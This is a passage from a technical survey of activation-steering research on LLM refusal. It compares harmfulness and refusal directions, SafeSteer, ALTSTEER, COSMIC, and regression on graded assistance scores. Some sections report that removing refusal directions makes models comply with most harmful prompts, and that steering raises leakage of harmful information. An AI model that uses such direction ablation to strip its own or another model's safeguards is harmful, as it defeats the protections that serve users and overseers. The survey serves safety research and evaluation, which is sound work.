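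Next, they tested two kinds of exception, harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At each position, they computed the mean activation for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones, then checked which mean was closer, on average, to the activations for each kind of exception. At the end of the instruction, the exceptions mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, with answered harmful requests near the refused harmful ones. At the last template token, the exceptions grouped by whether the model refused, although in Llama 2 this appeared only in later layers.

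This led them to extract a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the last template token. On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The refusal rate alone is therefore not enough to show that the two directions have different effects, even though their average cosine similarity was only about 0.1 on Llama 2.

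Zhao, Huang and colleagues designed a reply-inversion test to separate a model's judgment of harm from its tendency to refuse. After each instruction, they added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal. A model that judges the instruction more harmful should produce the agreeable word "Certainly", while a push toward refusal should favor "No".

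For harmless instructions, the unsteered models generally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the models answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The two directions can lead to opposite answers to the same question, which would be hard to explain if both represented the same judgment of harm.

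The test is good evidence that the refusal direction does not simply raise the model's estimate of harm. It is weaker evidence about what the harmfulness direction represents, because that direction still comes from harmful and harmless prompts with different topics. Moving a harmless request toward criminal topics might also make a model answer "Certainly". The harmless requests that models refused are some evidence against a simpler explanation, that the direction only detects alarming words. Many of these requests contain such words, as in a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room, yet their activations at the end of the instruction grouped with those of other harmless requests.

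Zhao, Huang and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mainly encodes surface-level refusal signals. A direction for degree of assistance, if read just before the reply, may therefore reflect how the reply will open more than how much help it will give. Their labels are not enough to tell, because the study counted refusals by stock phrases and did not grade the answers.

They also found that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of risk than refusal directions do. If one group of a contrast set contains more weapons requests and the other more fraud requests, the direction could partly reflect that difference. Pairing responses to the same request avoids this problem.

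### Reading activations when the request is the same

Holding the request fixed can leave no contrast at the usual token positions, because a model's activations at the end of a prompt depend only on the tokens up to that point. If a model receives exactly the same prompt twice and gives a safe completion once and full compliance the other time, the activations before the two replies are identical, so their difference is zero. At most, activations at the end of the prompt can show which kinds of response are likely.

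A researcher could hold the request fixed and change the system prompt, using one version to request bare refusals and another to request the explanatory, constructive refusals that *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to produce. The activations at the end of the prompt then differ, but part of the difference may come from the wording of the system prompts and could appear even if the model ignored its instructions.

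The alternative is to append each response to the same prompt and read activations over the response. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, do this with a model that accepts images and text. For each input $X$ they append a desired completion or an undesired one, and subtract the activations at the last token:

$$z_X = h(X^{+}) - h(X^{-})$$

For requests about illegal activity, one completion treats the request as harmful and the other treats it as safe. For legal, financial and medical questions, one completion treats the question as better suited to a human expert and the other as better suited to the AI. This second contrast is fairly close to a contrast in assistance, since a completion that defers to an expert usually gives the user less of what they asked for.

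Parekh and colleagues got better results from a separate vector for each input than from one average vector. Even when the contrasted responses answer the same request, what makes one more helpful than another may therefore differ between requests. Leaving the dose out of a medical answer, for example, may not shift the activations in the same way as leaving a step out of a lock-picking guide. The average direction keeps what these shifts have in common, and researchers should check how much that is.

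Averaging over tokens raises a problem with length. *SafeSteer* (2025) averages activations over all the tokens in a text, which can include both the prompt and the response. Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and mean activation $m_p$, and two responses have 10 and 180 tokens with the same mean activation $m_r$. The response makes up a third of the first text and nine-tenths of the second. Subtracting the first average from the second gives

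$$(0.90 - 0.33)\,(m_r - m_p) \approx 0.57\,(m_r - m_p)$$

The method would find a direction even though the two responses have identical average activations. Averaging over only the response tokens removes this artifact. Length can still affect the result if activations change as a response goes on, so it also helps to take the same number of tokens from each response.

The number of tokens to use is a compromise. A bare refusal might end after ten tokens, so a long window would exclude it. But a safe completion and a fully compliant answer can have the same introduction and diverge only when the details begin, so a short window would miss the difference. Morise instead divides each text into blocks of 32 tokens and averages the activations at the last four tokens of each block. This samples the whole text, but long responses contribute more blocks and therefore count for more unless the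 researcher gives each response equal weight.

Activations in the middle of a response reflect the text so far as well as what the model may write next. A direction extracted there might track the presence of detailed instructions in the text so far, and adding it to the activations might not make the model more likely to write them. For steering, a researcher may want to compare it with a direction extracted at the last template token, before the model starts writing, using system prompts to vary the response.

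### Where the responses come from

Responses sampled from the model under study are the most natural choice, because the activations then come from text the model would write. But a model that refuses a request 99 times in 100 will need about 100 samples to produce one answer. Requests that yield several kinds of response in only a few samples are probably borderline, and a direction extracted from them may not apply to requests that the model almost always refuses or almost always answers.

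A researcher can fill gaps in the contrast set faster by using system prompts to elicit particular kinds of response. The researcher then removes the system prompts and runs each response through the model again with the original request to read the activations. The instructions are no longer in the text, but they may still have affected the style of the responses, for example by making every safe completion begin with the same sentence.

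Responses written by people or other models allow the most control over content. But they can contain text to which the model under study assigns a very low probability, and its activations may partly reflect that. The worst arrangement would take safe completions from the model under study and full compliance from a less restricted one, because the direction would then include the difference between the two models' writing. Morise avoids this by using one model to write both kinds of response.

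The fully compliant responses could come from Canesse and colleagues, who collected 122,512 responses from eight open models and used a safety classifier, pairwise comparisons and manual review to select 50 clear failures from each model. These 400 responses all give actionable answers to harmful requests, since vague or merely suggestive ones were excluded. Each comes from a named model, so a researcher could sample or prompt for safe completions from the same model. However, fifty requests per model is a small set, and because the selection favors the most harmful answers, danger would vary strongly along with assistance.

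### Choosing a layer without refusal phrases

The 2024 method chooses among candidate directions by their effect on the probability of typical refusal words. This criterion fails when neither side of the contrast refuses. A safe completion and full compliance can both begin with "Here is", so a change from one to the other would not affect that probability.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, select directions from activations instead. They compute the same kind of candidates from harmful and harmless prompts. Then they find the 10% of layers where activations for the two groups are least similar, and compare activations there with and without each candidate. Let $\bar a$ be the mean activation for harmless prompts and $\bar b$ the mean for harmful ones. Adding the candidate on harmless prompts gives $\bar a_{+}$, and removing it on harmful prompts gives $\bar b_{-}$. COSMIC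 picks the candidate with the highest score,

$$S = \cos(\bar a_{+}, \bar b) + \cos(\bar a, \bar b_{-})$$

after excluding late layers and candidates that change the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much. A good candidate makes harmless prompts look harmful to the later layers, and harmful prompts look harmless. No one needs to specify what a refusal sounds like.

The most relevant test used a system prompt that made models refuse everything, so the replies did not distinguish the two groups. When this prompt applied only to the data for choosing among candidate directions, the results were close to normal. For example, removing the chosen direction from Qwen 2.5 72B made it comply with 89% of harmful prompts. When the prompt also applied to the data for computing the candidates, that figure fell to 17%, while the figure for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 63% to 84%. Selecting a direction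 by activations can therefore work without refusal phrases, but it doesn't reliably make up for a poor contrast set.

To adapt COSMIC, one could replace harmful prompts with texts that end in full compliance, and harmless prompts with the same requests followed by safe completions. Adding a candidate direction should then make safe completions resemble full compliance. Removing the projection onto that direction, however, could reduce assistance too far. In the worked example, full compliance has an assistance value of 1 and the safe completion 0.5, but removal would reduce the value to 0. Siu and colleagues also test affine concept editing, which instead replaces the projection with the average projection of a reference group. With safe completions as the reference, this would move full compliance to the safe completion's level.

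A more basic limitation is that a direction can get a high COSMIC score by reproducing differences in length or danger between the groups. At the layer where a researcher computes a difference in means, adding that difference to one group's average gives the other group's average exactly, whatever the groups differ in. The test is less trivial at later layers, but the problem remains. COSMIC is therefore best suited to choosing a layer after the researcher has balanced the groups for length and danger. The chosen direction then needs a test in which raters score how much each newly generated response helps.

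## Steering toward safe answers: SafeSteer and ALTSTEER

SafeSteer and ALTSTEER use steering to get safe answers that are more useful than a bare refusal. SafeSteer computes its vectors from safe and unsafe texts, while ALTSTEER compares explained refusals with bare refusals to the same requests. Both can change how a model answers harmful requests, but neither method's contrast covers the whole range from no assistance to full assistance.

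### SafeSteer's safe and unsafe texts

Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) developed the first version of SafeSteer in *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*. For each category of harm, such as hate speech or physical harm, they compute a difference in means by subtracting the average activation for unsafe texts in that category from the average for safe texts. They take the activations from each layer's attention step, where safe and unsafe texts separated best in preliminary experiments. While the model writes, the method adds a multiple of the vector at the same layer and every token position.

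Some of the unsafe texts come from CatQA, a dataset with 50 harmful questions in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 rewrote each question to make it harmless with as few changes as possible. For example, a question about exploiting self-checkout machines to steal goods became one about understanding the machines' weaknesses to prevent theft. Other unsafe texts come from BeaverTails, a large collection of prompts and responses with safety labels, and their safe counterparts come from its general "safe" category. A third contrast set compares the CatQA questions with Alpaca prompts.

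The CatQA pairs share a topic, so their vector should mostly reflect the harm or purpose of a question. But these texts contain no responses, so they don't vary in how much help someone gave. The BeaverTails texts can include responses, but the safe and unsafe ones answer different requests. The safe BeaverTails group can also mix opposite degrees of assistance, since a full answer to a harmless question and a bare refusal of a harmful one both count as safe.

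A "guided" variant comes closer to a contrast between responses. It averages activations over the text the model generates, then sorts them by whether GPT-4 rates that text safe. On BeaverTails, 3–7% of Llama 3 8B's responses were unsafe with guided vectors, compared with 1–3% with basic ones, but the guided vectors mostly made the responses more helpful. For terrorism and organized crime, the guided vector raised helpfulness from 0.48 to 1.79 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 4, while the basic vector raised it from 0.51 to 0.60. On CatQA, however, the guided vectors lowered helpfulness in all three categories on both models.

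### Low harm scores and broken text

With the rewritten CatQA questions as the safe group, steering reduced Llama 3 8B's unsafe responses from 80–92.5% to zero in all three categories tested. Coherence also fell, from 2.5–3.0 to 1.4–2.0 on the same scale. Llama 2 7B's unsafe responses fell much less, from 70–80% to 55–65%.

With Alpaca prompts as the safe group, Llama 2's unsafe responses fell from 80% to zero for both hate and physical harm. Some of this drop may come from incoherent text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues print four randomly chosen responses from this setting, and three are long strings of words such as "the" and "of", which a safety judge is unlikely to label unsafe. Average helpfulness rose slightly in these two categories, from 0.66 to 0.73 and from 0.78 to 0.93, but all four values are very low. Four examples are too few to show how often the text was incoherent, but the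 zero rates are weak evidence that the model gave safe answers.

In *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) made two changes to improve the quality of the answers. They extracted vectors from the safety-trained chat version of Llama 2 7B and used them to steer the plain version. They also restricted the safe group to prompt-response pairs in which the response contains some form of refusal. The second change is odd for a method that aims to avoid refusals, because the vector then points from unsafe texts toward refusals.

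Even so, few of the examples printed in the preprint *SafeSteer* are outright refusals. When asked for insults for someone pale, the steered model suggested telling a pale friend to get some sunlight. The preprint also includes failures. When asked for jokes about Mexican people, the steered model listed stereotypes about illegal immigration and drug cartels.

Ghosh and colleagues also steered the chat version. With a steering strength of 0.5, average helpfulness changed from 3.10 to 3.16 for child abuse, from 3.29 to 3.46 for hate speech, and from 3.30 to 3.03 for terrorism and organized crime. In a separate safety test, 7.3%, 2% and 2.7% of steered responses in these categories were unsafe. Two other steering methods did worse, except for one tie. The safety test has no unsteered figure for comparison, and it lists a strength of −0.5 instead of 0.5. The difference in sign may only be a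 convention, or the helpfulness and safety figures may describe different outputs.

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model that predicts human ratings of a response, and they do not seem to measure degree of assistance. The unsteered chat model scored above 3 out of 4 on harmful prompts, yet the same model refused every harmful request in Zhao, Huang and colleagues' test with the normal chat template. The difference may arise because BeaverTails prompts are milder, but a reward model trained on human preferences could also give a polite refusal a high score.

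### How ALTSTEER works

ALTSTEER begins with a refusal and then steers the model toward a reason or an alternative. The paper describes two vectors, both computed from 2,500 sampled BeaverTails examples, and three further steps.

The refusal vector $v_{\text{ref}}$ uses AdaSteer's contrast between harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers. For the alternative vector $v_{\text{alt}}$, the researchers run each prompt that the model refuses under two system prompts, one instructing it to give a one-sentence refusal followed by a reason and one safe alternative, and the other instructing it to give only a one-sentence refusal. The vector is the average activation for refusals with a reason and an alternative minus the average for bare refusals.

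Since the alternative vector may still contain some refusal, the next step removes its projection onto the refusal vector. Suppose activations have three coordinates, one for refusal, one for reasons and alternatives, and one for length. If $v_{\text{ref}} = (2, 0, 0)$ and $v_{\text{alt}} = (0.5, 1, 0.8)$, the result is $(0, 1, 0.8)$, which has no refusal component but the same length component as before. Removing one known overlap leaves other differences between the two groups in place, and it can also have drawbacks.

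A gate then limits steering to certain requests. At each of the model's $L$ layers, the method computes the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the prompt and that layer's refusal vector. If $c_1$ to $c_L$ are these similarities, the method steers only when their average is positive:

$$\frac{c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_L}{L} > 0$$

Finally, the steering strengths change as the response grows. At token $i$ of at most $T = 512$, they are

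$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}^{(0)}\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}^{(0)}\left(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

and the method adds both vectors, each times its current strength, at one layer near the middle of the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal strength starts at 1.5, falls to 0.75 by token 128 and would reach zero at token 512. The alternative strength starts at 1.0, reaches 1.5 at token 128 and would reach 2.0 at the end.

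### What the gate and the schedule contribute

On Llama, the gate switched steering on for 76.5% of harmful prompts, and 95.9% of the prompts that triggered it were harmful. This precision protects ordinary tasks. ALTSTEER barely changed accuracy on grade-school math problems, which was 74.3%, compared with 74.6% without steering. CAST, an earlier method with a different gate, reduced accuracy to 0.4%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, AdaSteer reduced accuracy on the same problems from 82.9% to 7.4%.

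The gate also makes ALTSTEER better suited to improving refusals than to preventing harmful answers. Its score measures how closely a request resembles ones the model refuses, so harmful requests that the model tends to answer may not trigger steering. This fits the results on BeaverTails, where Llama refused 74.9% of harmful prompts without steering and 73.8% with it.

There is no strong theoretical reason to set the threshold at zero. A layer's activations usually share a large common part, so the sign of the cosine depends partly on the angle between the refusal vector and that part. On both models, zero was the most accurate of the five thresholds tested. On Qwen, lowering the threshold to −0.1 reduced the gate's accuracy from 92% to 44%. Anyone using the method on another model should therefore check the threshold again.

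The evidence for the schedule is mixed. The researchers turned off the gate and counted responses that both refused and gave an alternative on two sets of 100 harmful prompts. The normal schedule achieved this on 96% of MaliciousInstruct prompts and 80% of JailbreakBench prompts, compared with 83% and 53% for constant strengths. The reverse schedule, which strengthens refusal and weakens alternatives over time, achieved 79% and 72%, so starting with refusal seems to help only moderately.

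Switching abruptly from the refusal vector to the alternative vector after the first sentence cut the rate of alternatives to 11% and 12%. Perhaps the model often ended its reply after a one-sentence refusal, before the alternative vector could have much effect. A useful schedule may need to apply the alternative vector from the start. The comparison does not include leakage, so it can't show which schedule is safest.

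### Safe alternatives and leakage

The main test used 1,345 harmful prompts from four datasets. GPT-4o judged whether each response refused and whether it gave an alternative. For responses that gave an alternative, it also judged whether they contained information that could help someone achieve the harmful goal. The leakage rate is the share of these responses that did. In the table, the first three columns of figures come from *ALTSTEER*, and the last is the alternative rate multiplied by the leakage rate.

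| Model and steering | Gave an alternative | Leakage rate | Gave a safe alternative | Gave an alternative and leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal vector only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 23.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, alternative vector only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALTSTEER | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 89.8% | 6.1% | 84.3% | 5.5% |
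| Qwen 2.5 7B, ALTSTEER | 90.3% | 8.0% | 83.1% | 7.2% |

On Llama, safe alternatives almost tripled, but the share of responses that gave an alternative and also leaked harmful information rose from about 2% to 13%. Most of these responses must also have contained a refusal, because only about 2% of ALTSTEER's responses gave an alternative without refusing. Counting refusals as successes would therefore count most of these harmful responses as successes.

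It is unclear how much of the leakage ALTSTEER caused. The unsteered Llama failed to refuse about 15% of the prompts, so ALTSTEER may have added alternatives to some answers that would have been harmful anyway. Those answers would count as leakage only after steering, because the leakage rate excludes harmful answers with no alternative. The published results don't include the total number of harmful responses before and after steering, which would be needed to find out.

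The alternative vector accounts for nearly all of the gain in alternatives, and for the leakage too. The leakage is unexpected because both groups used to build the vector consist of refusals, which shouldn't contain much harmful content. The vector may include a general tendency to be helpful, which also makes the model more willing to give what the user asked for. Or it may make responses longer, which leaves more room for harmful details. Only the first explanation would suggest that the vector partly tracks degree of assistance, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

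On Qwen, which already offered alternatives in response to most harmful requests, ALTSTEER made little difference and slightly reduced the share of safe alternatives. In smaller tests, it raised the share of JailbreakBench responses with both a refusal and an alternative from 91% to 98% on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and from 38% to 49% on Mistral 7B. On MaliciousInstruct, Mistral's share rose only from 42% to 43%. The method seems most useful for models that can offer an alternative when they refuse but usually don't.

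Plain prompting did at least as well as ALTSTEER on Llama. The researchers detected bare refusals with simple text rules and asked the model to rewrite them with a related safe guideline. On JailbreakBench, 87% of the resulting responses combined a refusal with an alternative, compared with 81% for ALTSTEER, and results on the other three datasets were equal or better. Rewriting averaged 1.6 model calls per prompt, while ALTSTEER needs one.

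In the same comparison, SafeSteer raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B responses with an alternative by only about two percentage points on three of the datasets, but from 16% to 92% on MaliciousInstruct. The 92% may reflect a copying error, because all three of SafeSteer's figures on that dataset are identical to ALTSTEER's. SafeSteer's average is 32.0%, but without MaliciousInstruct it would be about 27%, compared with 25% for the unsteered model.

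### What counts as an alternative

Under the judge's instructions, an explanation of why a request is harmful counts as an alternative, even if the response gives the user nothing else to use. The 61.1% therefore includes an unknown number of responses that only explain the refusal. In the printed example of a successful response, Llama declined to write a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, then offered information on finding and reporting them but supplied very little. Li and colleagues' taxonomy would separate these cases because it labels reasons, offers of alternatives and alternatives actually supplied separately.

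Within this definition, the labels appear fairly reliable. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 99% of refusal labels, 91% of alternative labels and 98% of leakage labels. A second judge, GPT-4o mini, found about twice as much leakage as GPT-4o across the Llama methods. Under this second judge, ALTSTEER's rate of safe alternatives was 51.9%, still well ahead of the next best method, AdaSteer, at 29.9%.

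### Length and the two system prompts

ALTSTEER's alternative vector comes from a much better contrast than SafeSteer's, because the request and the decision to refuse are the same on both sides. But the system prompts call for responses of different lengths, since a refusal with a reason and an alternative will nearly always be longer than a one-sentence refusal. The instructions also differ in length, with 17 words for explained refusals and 12 for bare ones.

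This matters more because *ALTSTEER* reads activations at the last token of the chat template. If that token comes just before the reply, the vector represents only the effect of an instruction to explain, which may include a plan for a longer reply and traces of the instruction's wording.

An appendix to *ALTSTEER* tests the effect of prompt wording by paraphrasing both system prompts twice and computing a new vector from each pair. On MaliciousInstruct, Llama refused and gave an alternative in 92% of responses with the original vector, 91% and 80% with the new vectors, and 16% without steering. The steering effect therefore does not depend on one exact phrasing.

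However, the paraphrases do not control for length. In every pair, the prompt for explained refusals is five or six words longer and asks for a reason and an alternative, while the other asks only for a short refusal. All three pairs could still succeed if the vector worked mainly by making Llama continue after its first sentence, since it might then add reasons and alternatives because they are the usual way to continue a refusal.

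A better control would add system prompts that ask for long refusals with no reason or alternative, perhaps ones that apologize and restate the request. It would also limit explained refusals to the same number of words, so that length should contribute little to the difference between the two groups. Separate prompts for a reason alone and an alternative alone would also help, since a reason and a usable alternative provide different amounts of assistance.

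Work by Son and colleagues gives some independent support for treating what follows a refusal separately from the decision to refuse. They split their two refusal directions, one for unsafe requests and one for unanswerable ones, into a shared part and a remainder perpendicular to it. With each full direction scaled to length 1, the shared part had a length of 0.92–0.95 and the remainder 0.32–0.39 at the layer where the directions were most similar. In later layers, the differences between the two kinds of refusal aligned with the grounds for refusing, such as missing knowledge or a safety policy. This makes it more plausible that a second vector can change the content of a refusal without reversing it, although the grounds for a refusal are not the same as the help it includes.

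Even with length controlled, ALTSTEER's vector would represent the form of a refusal and cover only part of the range of assistance. The refusals used to build it would score from 1 to 3 on Yuan and colleagues' four-level helpfulness scale. Neither the bare refusals nor the explained ones are meant to include any of the requested content, so the contrast between them does not determine where partial or full compliance falls. A fully compliant answer might project beyond the explained refusals because it helps more, or below the bare refusals because it contains no safety explanation. Placing all of these responses on one scale requires scored examples from every level.

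## Regressing activations onto graded scores

With scored examples from every level, a researcher can use linear regression to find the combination of activation coordinates that best predicts the score. The coefficients form the weight vector. Regression also uses differences within each group that a two-group contrast ignores, such as the difference between a useful safe completion and a vague one.

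### Origins in image and chess models

The method comes from medical imaging. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, studied a neural network that classifies images of breast tissue as tumor or non-tumor. An earlier method, TCAV, finds a direction by training a linear classifier to separate images that show a concept from random images. This suits concepts that are present or absent, but pathologists grade tumors partly by continuous measures, such as the size of cell nuclei. Graziani and colleagues therefore measured the nuclei in 300 image patches with known nuclei outlines, then used least squares to predict each measure from the network's activations. Each resulting vector points toward higher values of its measure.

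They then calculated how the predicted probability of a tumor changed with a small step along each vector. To get a relevance score, they divided the average change by its spread across images and multiplied the result by $R^2$, the share of variation in the measure that the regression explains. Two measures of nuclear texture were relevant. For one measure of shape, the Euler coefficient, $R^2$ was unstable and averaged close to zero, so its vectors might have been random directions. Its relevance score was also close to zero, whereas the TCAV score, which does not take the quality of the fit into account, did not rule it out. A regression always returns a vector, even if the activations contain no information about the score, so researchers need to check the fit before interpreting the direction.

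In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used regression to predict chess concepts from the activations of a network that had learned chess by playing against itself, and also from its raw input, the encoded board. The concepts ranged from the existence of a passed pawn to a full evaluation of the position. For many concepts, the activations gave more accurate predictions than the input, which suggests that the network computes relevant information instead of just passing on its input. McGrath and colleagues stress that these results show correlation, not causation.

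The same control is useful for assistance, where a researcher can try to predict the score from the text alone, using its length, its refusal phrases or an embedding (a vector that summarizes a text) from an unrelated model. If these predict the score as well as the activations do, the regression on activations gives little reason to think that the model represents assistance as such. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a text-based regression of this kind, which uses OpenAI text embeddings to predict graded harmlessness scores for 38,961 transcripts. This regression cannot provide a direction for steering, because the embeddings are not activations of the model to be steered.

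Another control is to shuffle the scores among the responses and refit the regression. This shows how much apparent structure the method produces by itself, which may be well above zero. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used activations to predict people's scores on psychological scales, then compared the correlations among the predicted scores with those in the human data. In one analysis, the slope relating the two sets of correlations was 1.96. With shuffled scores, the slope averaged 0.70, and none of the 100 shuffles reached 1.96.

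### Fitting a direction to scored responses

For each response $i$, the researcher records a score $y_i$ and an activation $x_i$ at a chosen layer, for example the average over the response tokens. They then center the activations and the scores by subtracting their averages across responses. Let $X$ be the matrix of centered activations, with one row per response, and $y$ the vector of centered scores.

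Ordinary least squares chooses the weight vector $w$ that minimizes the squared prediction error, $\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2$. This fails when there are more coordinates than responses. With 4,096 coordinates and 2,000 responses, some weight vector will almost always fit the scores perfectly, even if the scores are random. Ridge regression avoids this by adding a penalty for large weights:

$$w_\lambda = \arg\min_w \; \lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

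A larger penalty $\lambda$ makes the weights smaller and spreads them more evenly over coordinates that vary together.

Cross-validation is the usual way to choose the penalty. The researcher splits the data into, say, five parts, fits the regression on four and predicts the scores in the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set. The researcher chooses the penalty that gives the best predictions. All responses to the same request should be in the same part. Otherwise the regression can learn that a particular request tends to get low scores, and it will look more accurate than it would be on new requests.

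In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied phrases such as "men and women", where one word order is more common than the other. They predicted the strength of the preference for one order from the activations of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their data covered 75 phrases in eight languages, and they kept all eight versions of a phrase in the same part of the data split. Paraphrases of a request should also stay together when predicting degree of assistance. A stricter test would hold out whole categories of risk.

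The researcher can also center the data within each request, by subtracting the average activation and average score for that request's responses from those of each response. Suppose one request has responses scored 1 and 3, and another has responses scored 3 and 4. The regression then uses the gaps of 2 and 1, and is unaffected by the second request's higher average score. The topic and harmfulness of the request largely cancel, as they do in a contrast set that holds the request fixed.

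Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, reduce noise in another way. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answer a personality questionnaire in the roles of 406 fictional characters, which gave each character a score on five traits. Before fitting the regression for a trait, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score. They report that this made the fit more stable and gave the same directions across prompts. However, ten five-point questions per trait allow at most 41 scores, so each regression has at most 41 data points and thousands of coordinates. Many weight vectors would fit such data perfectly, and which one is chosen depends on the fitting procedure. For assistance, averaging by score would also preserve any difference in topic between the levels, such as most of the bare refusals being about weapons.

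The last step is to divide the weight vector by its length, which gives a direction for projections. If the researcher first standardized the coordinates by dividing each one by its standard deviation, the weights apply to the standardized values, and the researcher needs to divide them by the same standard deviations before using them on ordinary activations. This conversion is easy to overlook. Yang, Liu and colleagues fit their regression on standardized activations, but their formula for the steering vector, which they add to ordinary activations, doesn't include it.

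### How regression relates to the difference in means

The term $X^\top y$ in the ridge formula is, apart from a constant factor, the covariance between each activation coordinate and the score. This vector of covariances is the covariance direction,

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. When the penalty is very large, $\lambda I$ dominates $X^\top X$ and the weight vector points in nearly the same direction as $c$.

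With only two labels, the covariance direction is the difference in means. Suppose a share $p$ of responses have label 1, with average activation $m_1$, and the rest have label 0, with average $m_0$. The overall average activation is $p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$ and the average label is $p$. Therefore

$$c = p\,m_1 - p\,\bigl(p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0\bigr) = p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ changes only the vector's length, so the usual refusal direction is a special case of the covariance direction. Graded scores extend the refusal direction to more than two levels.

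With more than two levels, the covariance direction combines the differences between all pairs of levels and gives more weight to pairs that are further apart in score. If four equally common levels are scored 0 to 3, the pair 0 and 3 gets three times the weight of a neighboring pair. The steps from each level to the next then have total weights in the ratio 3:4:3. A contrast between the upper and lower halves weights these steps 1:2:1. A contrast between only the two extremes weights them 1:1:1, because the difference between the extremes is the sum of the three steps.

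These ratios change if some levels are rare. In Li and colleagues' survey, only 4% of responses to harmful prompts were partially compliant, so the middle of the scale would have little influence on a regression on those responses. A researcher can correct for this by collecting more responses from the middle or giving each level the same total weight.

### A worked example with assistance and length

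Suppose activations have two coordinates, assistance and length. Four responses have activations $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,2)$, with scores 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each score equals the assistance coordinate, but longer responses also tend to help more.

The two high-scoring responses average $(2.5, 1.5)$ and the two low-scoring ones average $(0.5, 0.5)$. The difference in means is $(2, 1)$, so this direction includes half a unit of length for each unit of assistance.

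For the regression, centering the activations and scores gives

$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top y = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without a penalty, the solution is $w = (1, 0)$, which gives length zero weight. Assistance alone predicts all four scores perfectly, and the second and third responses have different scores even though they are equally long.

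With a penalty of 1, the formula becomes

$$w_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.67 \\ 0.33 \end{pmatrix}$$

which happens to point the same way as the difference in means. The table shows how the direction changes with the penalty.

| Method | Vector | Length per unit of assistance |
|---|---|---|
| High mean minus low mean | (2, 1) | 0.50 |
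| Least squares | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.1 | (0.88, 0.18) | 0.20 |
| Ridge, penalty 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.50 |
| Ridge, penalty 10 | (0.30, 0.18) | 0.59 |
| Ridge, very large penalty | direction of (5, 3) | 0.60 |

The choice of penalty affects how much the direction reflects response length. Cross-validation selects the penalty whose weights best predict held-out scores, which may not give the direction least influenced by length. If longer responses also help more in the held-out data, a direction that includes length can predict the scores well. When activations are noisy, it may predict them better than a direction without length, because length provides additional information about the score.

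The numbers that the researcher assigns to the levels also affect the direction. Suppose the researcher scores full compliance as 4 instead of 3, judging the last step to be twice as large as the others. For the same responses, least squares now gives $(1, 0.5)$ instead of $(1, 0)$, because a straight line through assistance alone no longer fits the scores and adding length improves the fit. The covariance direction changes much less, from $(5, 3)$ to $(6.5, 4)$, which raises its ratio of length to assistance from 0.60 to about 0.62.

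### Levels with unknown spacing

Most assistance scales have an order but no natural spacing. On Yuan and colleagues' helpfulness scale, it is unclear whether the step from no value to general guidance is as large as the step from partly addressing a request to fully addressing it. Linear regression on the scores 1 to 4 assumes all the steps are equal.

Ordinal regression estimates the spacing from the data. The most common version keeps a single weight vector but adds a threshold between each pair of neighboring levels:

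$$P(y_i \le k) = \sigma(\theta_k - w \cdot x_i), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the threshold between levels $k$ and $k+1$. A larger value of $w \cdot x_i$ makes higher levels more likely. If two adjacent thresholds are close together, the level between them covers only a narrow range of $w \cdot x_i$.

Suppose the thresholds on a four-level scale are 1, 1.5 and 4, and a response has $w \cdot x_i = 2$. The probability that its level is 1 is $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$, that it is at most 2 is $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$, and that it is at most 3 is $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. Subtracting each value from the next gives about 0.27, 0.11, 0.50 and 0.12 for the four levels, so level 3 is the most likely. Level 2 is never the most likely level, whatever the value of $w \cdot x_i$, because its thresholds are only half a unit apart.

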